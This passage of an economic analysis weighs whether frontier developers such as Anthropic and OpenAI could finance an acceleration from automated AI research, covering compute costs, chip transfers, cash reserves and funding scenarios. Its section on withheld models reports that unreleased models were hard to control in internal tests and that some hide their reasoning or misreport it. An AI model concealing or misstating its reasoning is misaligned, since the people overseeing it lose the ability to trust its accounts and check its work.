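One experiment came closer to a whole research project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined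 work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

OpenAI's published figures, such as the 100-fold growth in the share of research compute that runs coding assistants, measure how much its researchers use AI, but not how much of the research AI directs. More recently, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who describe rapid advances at both companies in several fields, including AI research. Because these advances involve unreleased models, evidence from released models probably understates how far automation has gone.

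### What an acceleration would still have to buy

Once AI systems do the research, a developer still has to run copies of them, test their ideas and train the resulting models.

The copies are cheap to run. The safety project used about $18,000 of compute for 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $24 billion a year on research compute if research takes 60% of its compute. A tenth of that would pay for more than 100 million hours of such work, about as many as 50,000 people work in a year.

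Experiments would probably cost much more. The agents' method worked on small models but did not transfer cleanly to large ones, and a developer can discover that only by paying for a test on a large model. Anthropic expects large-scale research to depend mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. It also says a shortage of chips or energy could stall progress, though it thinks this unlikely.

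Final training runs are the easiest to postpone, and they take only a minority of R&D compute spending. A developer could keep improving an existing model through fine-tuning and better tools, and begin a large run only when new algorithms justified it. But if the best algorithms work only at larger scale, postponing the run also postpones most of the benefit.

A developer that needs more chips quickly has to take them from other uses. Suppose it controls a tenth of the world's AI compute and uses 60% of its share for research. The last column compares each transfer with ordinary growth, in which the developer's compute quadruples every year.

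| Chips available for research after the transfer | Increase in research compute | Equivalent ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| Its research chips and half of those serving customers | 1.3-fold | 2.5 months |
| All its own chips | 1.7-fold | 4.4 months |
| Half of the world's AI chips | 8.3-fold | 18 months |
| All of the world's AI chips | 17-fold | 2 years |

Even if the developer stopped serving customers altogether, it would gain less than five months of ordinary growth. Large gains require other companies' chips, many of which are under long contracts or held by rivals.

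Software could improve much faster than this. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and automation makes progress eight times faster, as in Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, efficiency triples every six or seven weeks. Moving half of the customer-serving chips would then provide the same gain as about 12 days of software progress. Moving them matters more if a shortage of experiments has slowed software progress, and a developer would also be most tempted to do it then.

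### What it costs to move chips away from customers

Anthropic's accounts show what the smallest of these transfers would cost. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, the company takes in $68 billion a year in revenue and spends $40 billion on compute and about $18 billion on other cash costs. The estimate here assumes that 40% of its compute serves customers and that it moves half of those chips to research. It also assumes that revenue falls in proportion to the compute serving customers and that other costs stay the same.

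Research then has 80% of the compute instead of 60%, an increase of one-third. Revenue falls by $34 billion a year. To cover the loss, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised $79.4 billion by selling shares in November, for a total of $226 billion. How long that lasts depends on its compute bill:

| Compute bill after the transfer | Cash shortfall in the first year | The money lasts |
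|---|---|---|
| Stays at $40 billion a year | $24 billion | over 9 years |
| Follows the contracts already signed | $54 billion | 33 months |
| Quadruples every year, as in the past | $86 billion | 18 months |

The first row is only a baseline, since Anthropic has already committed to paying more than it shows. Under its existing contracts, the company could finance almost three years of research even if it lost half its revenue. Most of the acceleration would take less time than that if Davidson and Houlden are right about its speed.

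OpenAI could afford the transfer for much less time. If it gave up half of its $10 billion in quarterly revenue, its adjusted operating loss would grow from $10.9 billion to about $16 billion a quarter. The $11 billion of new funding it had secured by early December would cover about two months of that loss, though it also has other cash.

The 40% share is the weakest assumption in the example. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. On revenue of $11.6 billion, serving customers would then have cost about $6.5 billion, more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute. Fees to cloud platforms may account for some of the difference, but the estimate suggests that customers could be using well over 40% of the chips. If they use 60%, the same transfer increases research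 compute by 75%, for the same loss of revenue.

A developer could also lose less revenue than this by dropping its least valuable customers first. It could stop serving free users, raise prices or limit heavy use on fixed subscriptions. Anthropic has less room to do this than OpenAI, whose free users accounted for 40–50% of its inference spending in 2025.

Renting more chips would be far cheaper, so the transfer makes financial sense only when there are almost none left to rent. The chips that Anthropic moves in the example cost it about $8 billion a year, and it gives up $34 billion of sales to free them. Even at twice the usual rent, it would do better to keep its customers and spend some of the revenue on renting other chips.

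Contracts signed earlier would add much more research compute than the transfer does. In the example, the transfer raises research compute from $24 billion to $32 billion a year. Anthropic's existing contracts provide an average of $116 billion of compute a year from late 2027 to 2030. If half of today's customer-serving capacity kept serving customers and the rest of that compute went to research, research would get about $108 billion a year. Most of the chips for an acceleration in 2028 would therefore come from contracts that Anthropic signed in 2026 or before.

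### Whether an acceleration could pay for itself

Better models can bring in money within months. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, or about $27 billion annualized. On the terms of Anthropic's deals, a gigawatt of compute costs $10.7 billion a year to rent, so the added revenue would pay for about 2.5 gigawatts. Serving the new customers would take a little over half a gigawatt at Anthropic's highest revenue per megawatt, leaving about two gigawatts for research.

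Profits alone would buy much less. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion. Chips and buildings for a gigawatt cost about $45 billion, so six months of profit would pay for about 35 megawatts. A developer that wants to own its hardware still needs investors, even if its sales are growing quickly.

Share prices can rise before the expected revenue arrives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic had already sold its shares at $83, so it would have to sell more to benefit from the increase. New shares worth 5% of the company would raise $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation and $75 billion at $1.5 trillion. The extra $25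 billion would buy about half a gigawatt of data centre capacity. The opening price lasted less than a day, so a developer cannot plan a data centre around such a peak.

If investors became convinced that an intelligence explosion had begun, valuations could rise much further. A developer valued at $10 trillion could raise $500 billion by selling a 5% stake, enough for 11 gigawatts at today's prices. But investors would have to believe that the developer would keep the profits. They might worry that rivals would copy its algorithms or that a government would take control of the company.

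Lenders would be slower to respond, since they receive the same interest however well the developer does. The acceleration could also change the value of the chips that secure their loans. Companies may pay more to rent a chip if it can do the work of ten AI researchers instead of one, but rents may fall if better software lets every developer serve its customers with a tenth of the chips. Lenders would have to judge which effect was stronger before lending much more than they do now.

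A developer can sign contracts far faster than suppliers can deliver, however it raises the money. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the prospectus of 26 October to $121.3 billion in the version filed a week later. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a developer that raised $100 billion on the first day of a one-year acceleration could not open such a site until about a year after the acceleration ended.

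During a fast explosion, new money can do little except move existing chips between users. If several developers bid for them, rental prices rise, but the total amount of AI compute stays almost the same. Some chips would move to research from uses such as advertising. The winning bidder would gain an advantage, but the industry would have to rely mostly on hardware that funders had paid for before the explosion began.

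A slower acceleration would need money throughout. If software progress doubled in speed and stayed at that pace for five years, competing developers would all have time to open new data centers, so each would have to keep earning or raising money to stay at the frontier. Investors could still stop funding them, and would have several years of results to inform that decision.

### Models that never go on sale

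Much of this assumes that a developer sells its best model. Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Both companies have found these models hard to control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

A developer that withholds a model still has to cover its development costs but makes no direct sales from it. The model's gross profit multiple, m in the self-financing condition, is then zero unless the developer earns money from it another way. The developer can keep selling older models, but they lose customers as rivals catch up. If the released models are eight months ahead of open-weight competitors, that lead could disappear in about eight months without a new release.

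The chips that served the departing customers would become available for research. A developer that keeps its best model private could therefore lose half its revenue and gain a third more research compute, as in the Anthropic example, but without choosing when this happened or which customers left. It would still have to pay its suppliers, which will cost Anthropic almost $6 billion a month over the coming year.

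The loss would be much smaller if every frontier developer held back at the same time, because customers could not switch to a better American model and the released models would keep their lead for longer. Followers might also progress more slowly, because they could no longer train on the best model's answers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This is consistent with the finances, since a developer that held back alone would lose customers to competitors.

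A developer can still make some money from a model it withholds. It could use the model to train a smaller one that is safer to sell. It could also sell the results of the model's work, as some insiders suggest, through products for business, science and mathematics. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, though a proof brings in no revenue by itself. A new drug or a better chip design might earn a great deal, but drug trials and chip production take years.

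If the private model makes research much faster, withholding it could loosen the funding limit. The developer would not have to use chips to serve the model to millions of people, and each improvement it found would make its hardware more useful. With half its revenue, Anthropic's reserves would last almost three years. A developer without such reserves would have to persuade investors to fund a model that they could not test and whose sales they could not observe, which would deprive those who pay in stages of the evidence they normally wait for.

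This advantage disappears if the model is also unsafe to use inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Researchers described advanced models that hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. A developer using such a model to design its successor would have to check the work closely. The developer would then earn nothing from selling the model and get slower automated research, while still paying for compute.

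### Early or late automation, with and without growing budgets

The date of automation and the supply of money combine in four ways. "Early" means by about the end of 2028, and "late" means after 2030.

| | Funding keeps growing | Funding flattens after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early automation | Software improves quickly while new data centres keep opening | Software improves quickly on about three-quarters of the compute expected for 2028 |
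| Late automation | Developers must pay for several more generations from revenue and outside capital | Compute falls far below trend, and automation itself comes years later |

If AI research is automated early, while funding is still growing, the main limits are physical and technical. Developers could afford more chips than factories can produce, and new data centers would open in time for later stages of the acceleration. Investors could do little to slow the first stages, because the necessary chips would already be running.

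Early automation of AI research with flat funding would be the clearest test of the software-driven view, because developers would have to get their gains from algorithms and the chips they already had. If the need to run experiments limits research, progress would soon fade, and more money could not help for at least another two years. Otherwise, flat budgets would hardly matter, provided developers could pay their bills until the new models earned money.

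If AI research is automated late and funding grows, the industry will have to use revenue to pay for generations of models that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Models would have to become useful enough to generate that revenue while still unable to do AI research by themselves.

People who expect a funding slowdown are picturing a case where automation comes late and funding stays flat. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would keep improving the models, but a developer two or four doublings short of automated research would need years longer to reach it. Investors would also have less reason to return, because slower progress would seem to confirm their decision to stop.

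Automation and funding also affect each other. Models close to doing AI research can probably do a lot of other office work, so they should bring in revenue and attract investors. Weak funding delays the models that might have restored investors' confidence. So the earlier AI research is automated, the more likely it is that budgets will be growing rather than flat at the time. Exceptions would probably come from outside the AI industry, such as a war or credit crisis that cut off money just as research became automated, or from safety concerns, if a developer automated its research with a model it considered too dangerous to sell.
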